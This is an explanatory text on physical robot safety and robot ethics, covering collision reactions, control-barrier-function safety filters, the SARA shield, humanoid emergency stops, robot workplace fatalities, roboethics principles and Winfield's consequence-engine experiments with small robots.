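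These results fit the crash tests, in which no reaction could soften a rigid blow to the head. The chest is softer and heavier than the head, so a collision with it lasts long enough for the robot to respond. Reactions also help when the robot keeps pressing. When the arm bent a dummy's neck at 0.2 m/s, the force kept growing until collision detection stopped it. But there were few human tests, and people's responses varied so much between blows that the team built the sled to get repeatable measurements.

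Each reaction has drawbacks. Stopping is not always safe, because the robot can leave a person pinned against a wall. The Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer survey also warns that a stopped robot may block or constrain someone. A retreating robot needs free space behind it. A robot that goes limp while holding a full cup of coffee over someone's lap could spill it on them.

Some contact is deliberate, and a robot that went limp at every touch would be of little use. DLR therefore lets a gentle push slow the robot along its planned path. A firmer push stops it, and a still firmer one moves it back the way it came. The robot treats contact as an accident and goes limp only when the force exceeds a higher limit. This rule is practical, but force is a crude guide to intention. A frail resident who loses her balance may press only lightly on the arm, while a nurse may shove it aside on purpose.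 The survey treats how to respond after a collision as a largely open problem that requires reasoning about the wider situation.

### Safety filters

A robot can continuously correct its movements instead of waiting for a collision or stopping at a fixed distance. A safety filter is software between the planner and the motors that changes the intended motion as little as possible to keep the robot within a set of safe states. The filter checks only the motion the planner produces, so the planner can be anything from a fixed program to a neural network.

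One common design uses a control barrier function. The engineer writes down a function *h(x)* of the robot's state *x*, which includes its position and that of the person nearby. The function is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The safe set is therefore every state with

h(x) ≥ 0

A rule that acted only at the boundary would come too late for a moving robot. The filter instead limits how fast *h* may fall:

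dh/dt ≥ −αh

The engineer chooses the positive constant *α*. Far from the boundary, *h* is large, so the robot may approach quickly. As *h* shrinks, the permitted rate of approach falls, reaching zero at the boundary. If the robot starts with *h* = *h*₀ and obeys the condition, *h* at time *t* is at least *h*₀e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

At each time step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. If *u_plan* is the command from the planner, it looks for the command *u* that

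minimises ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the planned command already meets the condition, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that meets the condition. For many robots, finding that command is a quadratic programme, a type of problem that a computer can solve hundreds of times a second.

In one dimension, the method reduces to a speed limit. Let *d* be the distance to a person who is standing still and *d_min* the minimum distance, so that *h* = *d* − *d_min*. If the robot approaches at speed *v*, then *h* falls at the same speed, and the condition becomes

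v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With a minimum distance of 0.5 m and *α* = 2 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 1.5 m away, at 1 m/s from 1 m away and at 0.2 m/s from 0.6 m away. If the planner sets a speed of 0.6 m/s, the filter does nothing until the distance reaches 0.8 m. The robot then slows smoothly, and one second later it is 4 cm outside the minimum distance. A larger *α* would let the robot keep its speed for longer and brake harder at the end.

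In two dimensions, the filter often changes the robot's direction as well as its speed. A robot passing the resident's chair loses some of its movement towards her but keeps its sideways movement, so it curves around her. If she is directly in its path, it may stop in front of her and stay there, because the filter corrects one step at a time and does not plan a route around her.

If the person walks towards the robot at speed *w*, the limit tightens to *v* ≤ *α*(*d* − *d_min*) − *w*. At a distance of 0.7 m and a walking speed of 1 m/s, the limit is −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If a wall behind it prevents this, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee fails.

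The simple formula also assumes that the robot can change its speed as quickly as the filter requires. In the example, the robot has to slow down at 1.2 m/s² when the filter first acts, which may be too much for a robot with a full tray. Engineers usually solve this by including the braking distance in the definition of safety. For a robot that can brake at rate *a*, they can use *h* = *d* − *d_min* − *v*²/(2*a*). A fast robot then reaches the boundary of the safe set at a greater distance than a slow one. ISO's formula includes the stopping distance for the same reason.

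### A shield that allows gentle contact

Keeping a distance is wasteful when contact would be harmless. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a system that keeps the robot's energy low only when contact is possible. SARA shield checks a complete short motion in advance and either accepts or rejects it, rather than using a control barrier function.

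In every control cycle, about 167 times a second on the team's robot, the shield goes through these steps:

1. It takes the next small step of the planned motion and adds a full braking manoeuvre to the end.
2. It calculates all the space that the robot could occupy during this motion and all the space that each part of the person's body could reach in the same time.
3. If the two do not overlap, no contact is possible and the robot may go ahead at full speed.
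4. If they overlap, the shield checks whether the robot could trap the body part against a table or between two of its own links.
5. It then compares the robot's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, that tool and that kind of contact.

If the motion passes, the robot carries out the planned step. If it fails, the robot performs the braking manoeuvre from the last motion that passed. The robot starts at rest and always has a checked way to stop, so under the shield's assumptions it stays safe indefinitely.

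Distinguishing free from trapped contact matters most for sharp tools. For a hand, the shield allows an edged tool 0.375 joules (J) if the hand can move away, but only 0.02 J if it can't. The team calculated that the arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg in one test position. At that mass, the limits correspond to speeds of roughly 0.42 and 0.10 m/s. The shield rules out trapping if the gap is wider than the body part or if the robot is moving away from the surface.

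To measure how much safety methods reduce a robot's output, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people stacking blocks, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling parts within reach of a stationary robot. They then simulated how much of its planned motion the robot would have completed under different safety methods. The figures below are for a robot with a blunt tool, relative to a robot with no safety method.

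| Safety method | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still avoids contact | 59.2% |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapped | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

In a trial on a real robot, the shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. Its advantage over keeping a distance is large. The gain from classifying contacts is harder to interpret because the paper lists the same energy limits for free and trapped contact with a blunt tool, so classification should have made little difference in that case.

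The researchers also drove the robot into a force-measuring device and a pendulum, and no collision exceeded its limit. In the trapped-contact tests, however, they entered the imaginary person's position by hand. These tests support the energy calculation but don't show whether the robot would have found a real person in time. The shield limits only the initial impact, so a separate reaction has to release anyone the robot traps.

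### What the guarantees assume

A proof that a robot is safe applies to a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. For SARA shield, the model has to bound the errors in the arm's movements and include every object against which the robot could trap someone. Including every object is realistic in a factory cell where the surroundings stay fixed, but harder in a care home, where staff rearrange chairs every day. The energy limits for sharp tools are also based on injury experiments with animal dew claws and assume that human skin behaves similarly.

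The proof also depends on perception. Thumm and colleagues tracked people with a motion-capture system and assumed a known maximum for its error and delay. They say that laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it, but the error has no known maximum when a camera misses a person behind a door. A control barrier function has the same weakness, since the filter calculates *h* from the measured distance and will allow a dangerous movement if the sensors don't detect the person.

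The shield also relies on two assumptions about people. The first is that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, which is lower than the 2.0 m/s that Bricher and Müller use at close range. The second is that nobody moves into the robot in a way that makes the impact worse. Someone who trips and falls may break both assumptions. A freely falling object exceeds 1.6 m/s after falling only 13 cm, and falls are among the most common accidents in a care home.

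A robot can avoid only the dangers that its designers have described to it. SARA shield has limits for blunt tools and for three kinds of sharp ones, but none for heat. It would let the robot tip scalding coffee over the resident as long as the arm moved slowly enough. An engineer could add a rule that keeps a full cup upright, and some filters now choose such rules based on what the objects are.

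### Robots that fall when they lose power

Every method described so far relies on the robot being able to stop, but a two-legged robot can stop safely only if it keeps its balance. The history of Digit, a humanoid that Agility Robotics makes for warehouses and factories, shows how one manufacturer has dealt with this problem.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over if it lost communication with the controller. Agility later moved the controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that after someone presses the emergency switch, the motors stay powered until the robot has stopped gently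 without falling. Even so, Agility kept these robots behind barriers, because a controlled stop was not enough to protect people nearby.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot uses sensors and AI software to detect people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. This makes sense as engineering, because a robot that is already low has much less distance to fall if its power or balance fails, though the headline attributes the movement to fear.

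Agility calls this cooperative safety, meaning that robots share a space with people at a safe distance. It is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to power and force limiting, and Digit 5 is not meant to help people out of chairs. The company sees factories as the first step towards homes. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

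The evidence for Digit 5 so far comes mostly from its maker, Agility. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for the robot's human-detection system, says the two companies will check the software against functional-safety standards before final third-party certification. ISO is still writing ISO 25785-1, a dedicated standard for industrial robots that have to balance, and Agility is contributing to it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that standards lagged behind the technology.

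Sitting down also takes time, which ISO's distance formula has to include. If a humanoid needed two seconds to reach a stable seated position, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m before it was seated. The robot would have to detect her from further away than that, which it could not do if she came round a corner two metres away.

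## How did research on robot safety come to include ethics?

The car industry's first robot went to work in 1961, taking parts out of a die-casting machine. Most robots of that generation could not sense people, so factories ran them inside cages or cells. To keep people safe, a caged robot only had to stop when somebody opened the gate.

### Why the fence was not enough

On 25 January 1979, workers at a Ford casting plant in Michigan decided that a one-ton robot was fetching parts from storage too slowly. Robert Williams, who was 25, climbed into the storage rack to speed things up. The robot kept running, and its arm hit his head and killed him. He was reportedly the first person killed by a robot (Schneier and Ottenheimer, *Robots Are Already Killing People*, 2023). Williams's family sued the manufacturer, claiming that the robot had no safety mechanisms and did not make a warning noise.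 The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that the jury took two and a half hours to award them $10 million.

A death in July 1984 shows how even an experienced worker can get past a safety barrier. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, describes a die-casting operator with fifteen years' experience who had finished a week's robotics course three weeks earlier. Despite his training and warnings from fellow workers, he got past a safety rail, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor. The gate in the rail had an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens, but he seems to have gone over, through or around the rail instead. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole, in a space he apparently thought was safe because the arm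 did not reach it.

NIOSH recommended better barriers, backup sensors and a rule that operators should never be within reach of a running robot. But robots jam, and somebody has to go in and clear them. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, at least 24 of which happened during maintenance. The remedy for these older machines is to cut the power completely and lock it off before anyone enters. Stopping one robot can hold up a whole production line, however, which gives factories a reason to skip this step.

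These deaths raise ethical questions about employers and manufacturers, but not about how a robot should choose between actions, because in each case the robot only needed to stop.

### Robots that work beside people

A fence can't protect a person who has to work next to the robot. In December 2012, BMW introduced a slow-moving robot at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, to help insulate car doors. A worker holds the material in place while the robot spreads it out and glues it down. Service robots in hospitals also move among people, many of them untrained. Murashov, Hearl and Howard conclude in *Working Safely with Robot Workers* that isolation is "no longer an option" for such machines. All three worked at NIOSH, which three decades earlier had told employers to keep people out of robots' reach.

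They begin their paper with Asimov's First Law and ask how well workplaces are applying it. They want robots to move predictably, so that nobody is frightened or startled. They also tell designers to consider the social and ethical implications of giving robots autonomy, partly because people credit humanlike robots with abilities the robots lack. This mistake can be physically dangerous, since someone who wrongly assumes that a robot has seen her may step into its path.

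The engineers at DLR had referred to Asimov earlier. They called a second film of their impact studies, which involved robots of up to 2,500 kg, "Approaching Asimov's 1st Law II", and Haddadin (2011) reused the phrase as the subtitle of his dissertation, *Towards Safe Robots*. The word "approaching" was accurate because the crash tests addressed only the half of the law that forbids robots to injure people.

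### Duties for people

Other roboticists thought the duties belonged to people. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist from Genoa, points out that nuclear physicists, bioengineers and computer scientists had all faced the consequences of their research late and only under pressure. He wanted roboticists to start sooner. Roboticists held the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo in January 2004, and Veruggio (2010), in *Roboethics*, dates the official use of the word "roboethics" from that meeting.

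Participants at Sanremo disagreed about whether roboticists had a special responsibility. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who summarised the debate, found that some saw their work as purely technical and disclaimed any ethical responsibility. Others cared about immediate questions, such as whether robots complied with existing conventions, and a third group worried about long-term effects on society.

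A workshop in Genoa in early 2006 then produced a roadmap for the field. *The Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio and Operto, 2007) covers the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, not any artificial ethics in the robots themselves. Veruggio regards existing robots as tools that are unaware of their makers' choices, so the makers bear the moral responsibility. He would call a robot a moral agent only if it had a conscience and could freely choose its actions while fully understanding their consequences.

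Veruggio also thought that robots that learn pose a problem for this view. Their makers can only partly explain, predict or control how these robots behave around people. A manufacturer can still be responsible for behaviour it did not foresee, but it cannot have written a specific rule for that behaviour.

In 2009 the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods rewrote the Three Laws for the people who deploy robots. Woods complained that the prevailing view of robots was "anti-people, pro-robot" (Ohio State University, *Want Responsible Robotics?*, 2009). Murphy and Woods objected to the First Law mainly because it makes the robot responsible for safety. In law, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set the robot up badly or failed to stop it. A robot would count as a moral agent only if it could answer for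 its own actions when asked.

Murphy and Woods thought their own profession needed reminding about safety. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without getting all the necessary permissions, and was stopped in Kansas. Murphy and Woods argued that research groups that would rather ask for forgiveness than permission have a poor safety culture, which could spread to industry.

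In September 2010 two British research councils brought together specialists in technology, law, the arts and social science to discuss robotics. One participant sketched three laws for roboticists on the back of an envelope, and a small group that included Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson worked on them and added two more. Winfield (2011) called the results "moral precepts" for the people who research, design, supply and maintain robots. Bryson (2016) explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the first three were meant to correct Asimov's laws.

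| Asimov (1942) | Murphy and Woods (2009) | British principles (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. | People may not deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. | People should not design robots mainly to kill or harm, except for national security. |
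| A robot must obey people. | A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. | People are the responsible agents and should design and run robots to comply with the law and with basic rights, including privacy. |
| A robot must protect itself. | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly. | People should make robots safe and secure, as they would any other product. |

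The other two British principles forbid designs that deceive vulnerable users and require that people can find out who is responsible for a robot. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) suggests a public register like the one for cars. It also discusses a care robot that records a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. Its medical benefits have to be balanced against that person's privacy and right to control their own life, including the right to refuse treatment. The drafting group considered a phrase that would let owners build self-defence into their robots, but deleted it. The principles later became part of BS 8611, a British standard for the ethical design of robots.

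According to Bryson, the academics at the meeting agreed that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma. People invest so much of themselves in machines that a company or government could escape blame for a decision by presenting a robot as responsible. The principles guard against this by always making a person accountable.

Neither rewriting keeps Asimov's clause about inaction. A robot could follow all five British principles and still roll past a resident who had fallen. Murphy and Woods's laws come closer to covering this case, because a robot that responds to people according to their roles might be expected to react to a patient on the floor. It would first have to recognise the patient and work out what she needs. Murphy and Woods acknowledge the irony that their laws, which are addressed to people, would require more capable robots.

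### Ethics inside the machine

Other researchers wanted robots to handle such cases themselves. The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach made the best-known case for this in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. They distinguish operational morality, in which designers and users make all the moral decisions, from functional morality, in which the machine can assess and respond to some morally important features of a situation. Operational morality can achieve less as machines act more freely in situations their designers did not foresee. Wallach and Allen ask whether there is a moral imperative to try to build ethical robots, and Winfield summarises their answer as a qualified yes.

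They and the researcher Iva Smit had already described the main ways of building one. A programmer can give the machine explicit principles, train it on examples of good and bad behaviour, or combine the two.

Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun came to a similar conclusion in 2009, starting from safety law. They argued that the rules for industrial robots assumed isolated machines doing predictable work. Robots that share homes and streets with people pose what they called open-texture risk, the risk of unpredictable interactions in surroundings that nobody has arranged in advance. As a partial remedy they proposed safety intelligence, a set of built-in restrictions on a robot's decision-making that keep its behaviour safe as its autonomy grows. They doubted that safety intelligence could be based on Asimov's laws.

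Putting ethics into a robot is more compatible with the British principles than it may seem. A manufacturer can be fully accountable for a robot whose software weighs harms to people, just as it is for one whose software limits force. Winfield, who had helped draft the principles, later worked on machine ethics as well.

### Winfield changes his mind

Winfield wrote in his *Very Short Introduction to Robotics* that robots cannot be ethical, but by October 2013 he was telling a conference that a minimally ethical robot was possible. In *Ethical Robots*, Winfield (2013) calls the change "a slow conversion from sceptic to believer" and credits his collaborator Michael Fisher, who had kept arguing that the idea deserved serious thought. In 2025 Winfield dated the change to 2014, but his 2013 post shows it came earlier.

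The idea grew out of a design for keeping robots safe in unpredictable places. The robot carries a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Before acting, it tests each possible next action in the simulator and blocks those with unsafe results. Its ordinary controller then picks from the remaining actions. Winfield drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had described how some creatures test an action in their heads before they risk it. The design resembles a safety filter, but it compares whole actions instead of correcting individual motor commands.

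Winfield then found it "surprisingly easy" to extend the design from safety to ethics. He imagines a person who is not looking where he is going and is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A nearby robot has four possible next actions, two of which, standing still and turning left, are safe for the robot. If it simulates only its own future, it will choose one of these. If it also simulates the person, it can predict that he will fall in either case, but not if it gets in his way and collides with him. The robot normally uses such predictions to avoid collisions, but here they give it a reason to collide with the person.

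Ethical behaviour in robots had seemed impossible, but it now looked manageable because Winfield was considering a very simple form of it. A passer-by who stops the walker may well be a good person, but she also has to foresee the fall, and a machine can do that. Developers already used mature robot simulators to test code before running it on real machines. The robot would need a simulator running on board while it worked, and a fixed rule to prevent harm to the person. Winfield and his colleagues later tested this design using small robots, one of which stood in for the walker.

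Winfield made only modest claims for the robot's ethics. The design appeared to implement Asimov's First and Third Laws, which he expected would not satisfy a moral philosopher. It also leaves out the Second Law, so nothing in it makes the robot consider what the person wants. The robot would stop someone who meant to climb down into the hole just as it would stop someone who hadn't seen the hole. Winfield still hoped that even minimal ethics would help users trust robots. He worried that people might think a machine with some moral agency deserved rights, but at the time he judged that the benefits far outweighed such hazards.

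### Rules in English

Winfield's robot, like a motor controller, can use the First Law only after a programmer has turned it into numbers. Asimov's robots understood the words, which his critics considered one of the least realistic things about them. In 2009 Murphy and Woods wrote that robust understanding of natural language was still just out of reach. Boden and colleagues asked how a robot could obey all human orders "when even people get confused about what instructions mean".

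Large language models have removed much of this obstacle. They accept ordinary sentences as input, so a developer can give the model that directs a robot the rule "Do not hand hot drinks to anyone whose hands are shaking" without first defining "hot" or "shaking" in code. Developers have since written lists of such rules, known as robot constitutions. In principle, a nurse could add a rule for a single resident, which she could not do with a force limit or barrier function.

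A written rule is also less dependable than a limit in a motor controller, because the model may misread it or fail to apply it. Another objection Boden and colleagues raised to the First Law was that no robot could know every way a person might come to harm. That is still true, but researchers can now describe a scene to a model and count how many of the dangers it identifies.

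## Can a robot protect people by predicting what will happen to them?

By 2014 Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu had built a working version of the robot Winfield had imagined stopping a walker from falling into a hole. Blum programmed the robots. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) calls the robot's simulator a consequence engine because it estimates the consequences of each action the robot could take next.

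### How the consequence engine works

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can also drive the robot without it. Its simulator contains a map of the surroundings and their hazards, a model of the robot with a copy of its controller, and a model of anyone else who is moving about. The engine repeats these steps for as long as the robot is running:

1. A tracking system supplies everyone's current position and direction, and the simulation starts from there.
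2. The simulator plays out one possible action, moving the robot and the people forward together.
3. An evaluator scores the result for the robot and for each person.
4. Once the engine has tried every action, a separate set of rules compares the scores and steers the controller towards some actions and away from others.

A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. The scores for the walker and the hole are as follows.

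| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the least bad outcome for the person. Here the person's scores differ between actions, so the robot moves ahead and to the right, into her path.

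This rule gives the person absolute priority. The robot would drive into the hole to lower her score from 1 to 0, even though this might destroy the robot and spare her only a scratch. The first part of the rule also has an odd consequence, because it counts her as "equally safe" when every action leaves her in the same serious danger. If the robot is too far away to help, all four of her scores are 10 and it looks after itself. A human bystander in that position would shout, which isn't one of the robot's available actions.

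### One rescue, then two

The team tested the consequence engine with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in a 2.2 by 1.8 m arena. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. One robot, named A after Asimov, had the engine. Another, H, stood in for a human. H could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and it headed straight towards it.

A's simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough for 30 possible actions of 10 seconds each. Each action was a movement to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and A's destination. To score this many actions, the team replaced the table with two mathematical "pulls". One drew A towards its destination. The other, which was stronger, drew A towards another robot when the simulator predicted danger for that robot. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis,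 Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that the pulls' relative weights reproduced the priorities of the simple rule.

When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, cut H off and then carried on to its destination. A saved H in every run, but partly because H's obstacle avoidance made H turn away as A came close. The walker in the original example was in danger because he wasn't looking where he was going, so a robot could not rely on him to swerve.

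Winfield (2014) writes in a blog post that the team wanted to report more than "we built it and it works just fine", so it added a second proxy, H2, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, A saved both proxies 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

The 14 failures are interesting because A had enough time to save one of the two proxies. In the videos, it started towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering, though he conceded to a reader that the robot has no mind.

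This happens because the engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of its last choice. When both proxies are equally close to the hole, the two rescues score almost the same, and a slight wobble in either path can change which one scores higher. At top speed A covers 5 cm between decisions. One step towards H and one towards H2, each reasonable on its own, can therefore leave A about where it began, while both proxies have moved 7 cm closer to the hole. Most of A's successes came from luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected danger for one proxy first.

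Making the robot stick to its first decision would be "just as bad", according to workshop slides by Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015). A robot that never reconsiders would keep chasing H even after H had turned away or become impossible to reach. A better cure is to let the robot switch only when the other rescue becomes better by a clear margin. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. For an exact tie, the robot could choose at random and then commit. One of Winfield's readers pointed out that the robots in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* do this.

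The team deliberately left out any rule for choosing between H and H2 because it believed ethicists should write it. That is a good reason not to decide whom to save, but it hardly justifies A's wavering between the two. Almost any rule that made A commit to one proxy would have been better than losing both.

### Humanoid robots with an ethical layer

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the design to small humanoid NAO robots. They put the simulator and the scoring into an ethical layer, a separate component that checks the controller's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. Engineers can inspect this layer, and perhaps formally verify it, without analysing the rest of the robot. They can also change what the robot protects by rewriting a few lines of code, which could make its behaviour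 better or worse.

In a 3 by 2.5 m arena, a red NAO robot stood in for the human and a blue one had the ethical layer. The robots could walk to two small tables, one of which was designated as dangerous. About once a second, the layer inferred which table the red robot was heading for from where it was looking. It then evaluated up to five destinations for the blue robot: the two tables and three points along the red robot's predicted path. It discarded any point that the blue robot could not reach first.

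For each remaining place, the layer simulated both robots walking in straight lines and stopping if they came within half a metre of each other. It then scored each robot's safety from its final distance *d*, in metres, to the dangerous table:

safety = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the red robot's safety was 0.75 or less, meaning it was within about 36 cm of the table, the score depended only on that safety value. Above 0.75, the score depended on the blue robot's own safety and on whether it was obeying an order. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants in the formula arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar behaviour.

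They ran the same code in four experiments, each of which tested part of the ranking in Asimov's laws.

| Situation | What the blue robot did | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| It starts towards the dangerous table, with no orders and nobody at risk | Went to the safe table | Self-preservation |
| The red robot orders it to the dangerous table | Obeyed | Obedience before self-preservation |
| The red robot walks towards the dangerous table | Blocked its path, ending up closer to the danger than the red robot did | Human safety before self-preservation |
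| The same, but the red robot has ordered it to the safe table | Blocked its path, then carried out the order | Human safety before obedience |

The experiments show that a robot can apply the three laws in order once somebody has turned them into distances, but they are a long way from showing that a robot can protect a person. The blue robot walked at 8 cm/s and the red one at 3 cm/s, which gave the blue robot time to get in the way. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed ISO assumes, would be 20 times as fast as the blue robot. The red robot also stopped whenever the blue one came within half a metre, whereas a person could step around it.

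The robot's model of a human assumed only that she walks straight to her goal, is less safe the closer she gets to the dangerous place, stops for the robot and likes it to obey her. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the human model to be the hardest part of an ethical layer, but they argue that it only has to suit the robot's tasks. They cite RIBA, a nursing robot that lifts patients out of bed and uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable they are.

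*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, makes a larger claim for simulation. It argues that if a robot predicts hazards as it goes, its designers do not need to analyse every hazard in advance. Simulation does save them from analysing every situation, but they still have to tell the robot what the hazards are. The e-puck could work out what would happen from any starting position only because somebody had told it where the hole was. It would have let H drive off the edge of a table, because nobody had told it about that hazard.

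To prevent needless switching, the ethical layer enforces the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test this rule with two people in danger, where it could cause a new problem. If two rescues had the same score, the layer would enforce neither, and the robot would carry on with whatever it was doing.

Whether this counts as ethics is debatable. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read the e-puck paper. She thinks any plausible moral theory must pay some attention to consequences, so the robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration" even if it can't choose the right action all things considered. Winfield classes the robot as an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale. He also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it must follow its coded rules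 and cannot justify its actions.

### When standing still is the harmful choice

In the table of four actions, standing still gives the person a score of 10, and no other action is worse for them. Writing in The Conversation, a robotics researcher at the University of Hertfordshire makes the same point about a care robot that might need to catch an old person who falls. Such a robot has no safe state to enter, so it needs to predict correctly what will happen if it does nothing and if it steps in.

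Suppose a resident is walking towards the top of a staircase and will fall with probability *p* unless the robot blocks her. Multiplying severity by probability, as in a simple risk assessment, gives standing still an expected score of 10*p*. Blocking her means a collision, which scores 4 whether or not she would have fallen. The robot should therefore block her if

10p > 4, or p > 0.4

If she is as likely to fall as not, the robot blocks her, and half the time it will have run into someone who was about to turn into her own room. Unlike an unnecessary emergency stop, which only wastes time, an unnecessary rescue can injure someone. Winfield's engine assumed that H would continue in a straight line, without calculating probabilities, and corrected the prediction every half second. This worked because the team had programmed H to go straight.

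The answer also depends on the score of 4 for a collision. For a woman in her eighties, a collision could mean a broken hip, and a designer who scored it 8 would raise the threshold for stepping in from 40% to 80%. If the designer scored it 10, the robot would never step in, because every action would leave her with a 10 in Winfield's table. The rule would then treat her as equally safe whatever the robot did, and the robot would look after itself. The designer's opinion of collisions can therefore change what the robot does even when its view of the staircase and its prediction of the fall stay the same.

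The robot does not account for harms that its designer leaves out. Winfield's scores cover falls and collisions, but not fright or annoyance at being unable to go where one wants. A care robot that scored only these harms would do best by keeping all residents in their chairs, where they can't fall down the stairs.

The third choice is how far ahead to look. With a 10-second horizon, the e-puck could detect that H was in danger only when H was within 70 cm of the hole, and by then it could travel at most a metre to help. A 20-second horizon would double both distances, but the laptop could simulate only 15 actions in the same time. The predictions would also be less accurate. If H's heading is off by 10 degrees, its predicted position is wrong by 12 cm after 10 seconds and by 25 cm after 20. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the same heading error makes the predicted position wrong by almost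 3 m after 10 seconds.

Even a good prediction can come too late. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine on a grid of 25 squares, in a form they could check formally. Their robot could not tell that either of two simulated humans was in danger until the humans had moved, so it first headed for the safe corner nearest its destination. From there, it sometimes could not reach one of the humans without falling into the hole between them. To rescue people reliably, a robot might have to take up a useful position before anyone is in danger.

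A longer horizon also lets a robot foresee more harms. A robot that predicts only ten seconds ahead leaves the resident alone when she refuses a pill, because it cannot connect the refusal with an illness next month. If it predicted a year ahead, it could make that connection, but it might also find a reason to interfere with what she eats for breakfast. A short horizon therefore protects her from interference, although Winfield and colleagues discuss their ten-second horizon only in terms of computing limits.

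A robot that evaluates one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises consequence engines for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a robot's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. Suppose a care robot blocks a resident's way twenty times in an afternoon, each time to prevent a small risk. Each block might be justified, but together they keep her in her room until evening. The running total would include this harm only if the designer counted being blocked as a harm.

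A safety engineer could try to keep stopping as the robot's safe state by treating rescue as an extra. The robot would still stop whenever it was in doubt, and anyone it failed to save would be no worse off than without a robot. This is a sensible way to build a first version, but the argument fails once people rely on the robot. If a care home sends its night staff home because a robot is patrolling the corridor, the robot may stop when in doubt and leave a resident on the floor until morning.

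### Keeping people's options open

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggest a way to avoid listing harms one by one. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose that a robot should preserve and increase people's ability to affect the world. They measure this ability with empowerment, a quantity from information theory:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here *A* is what the person does over the next few steps and *S′* is what she senses afterwards. *I* is the mutual information between them, the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The maximum is taken over all the ways she could choose her actions, so the result measures what she could do rather than what she actually does.

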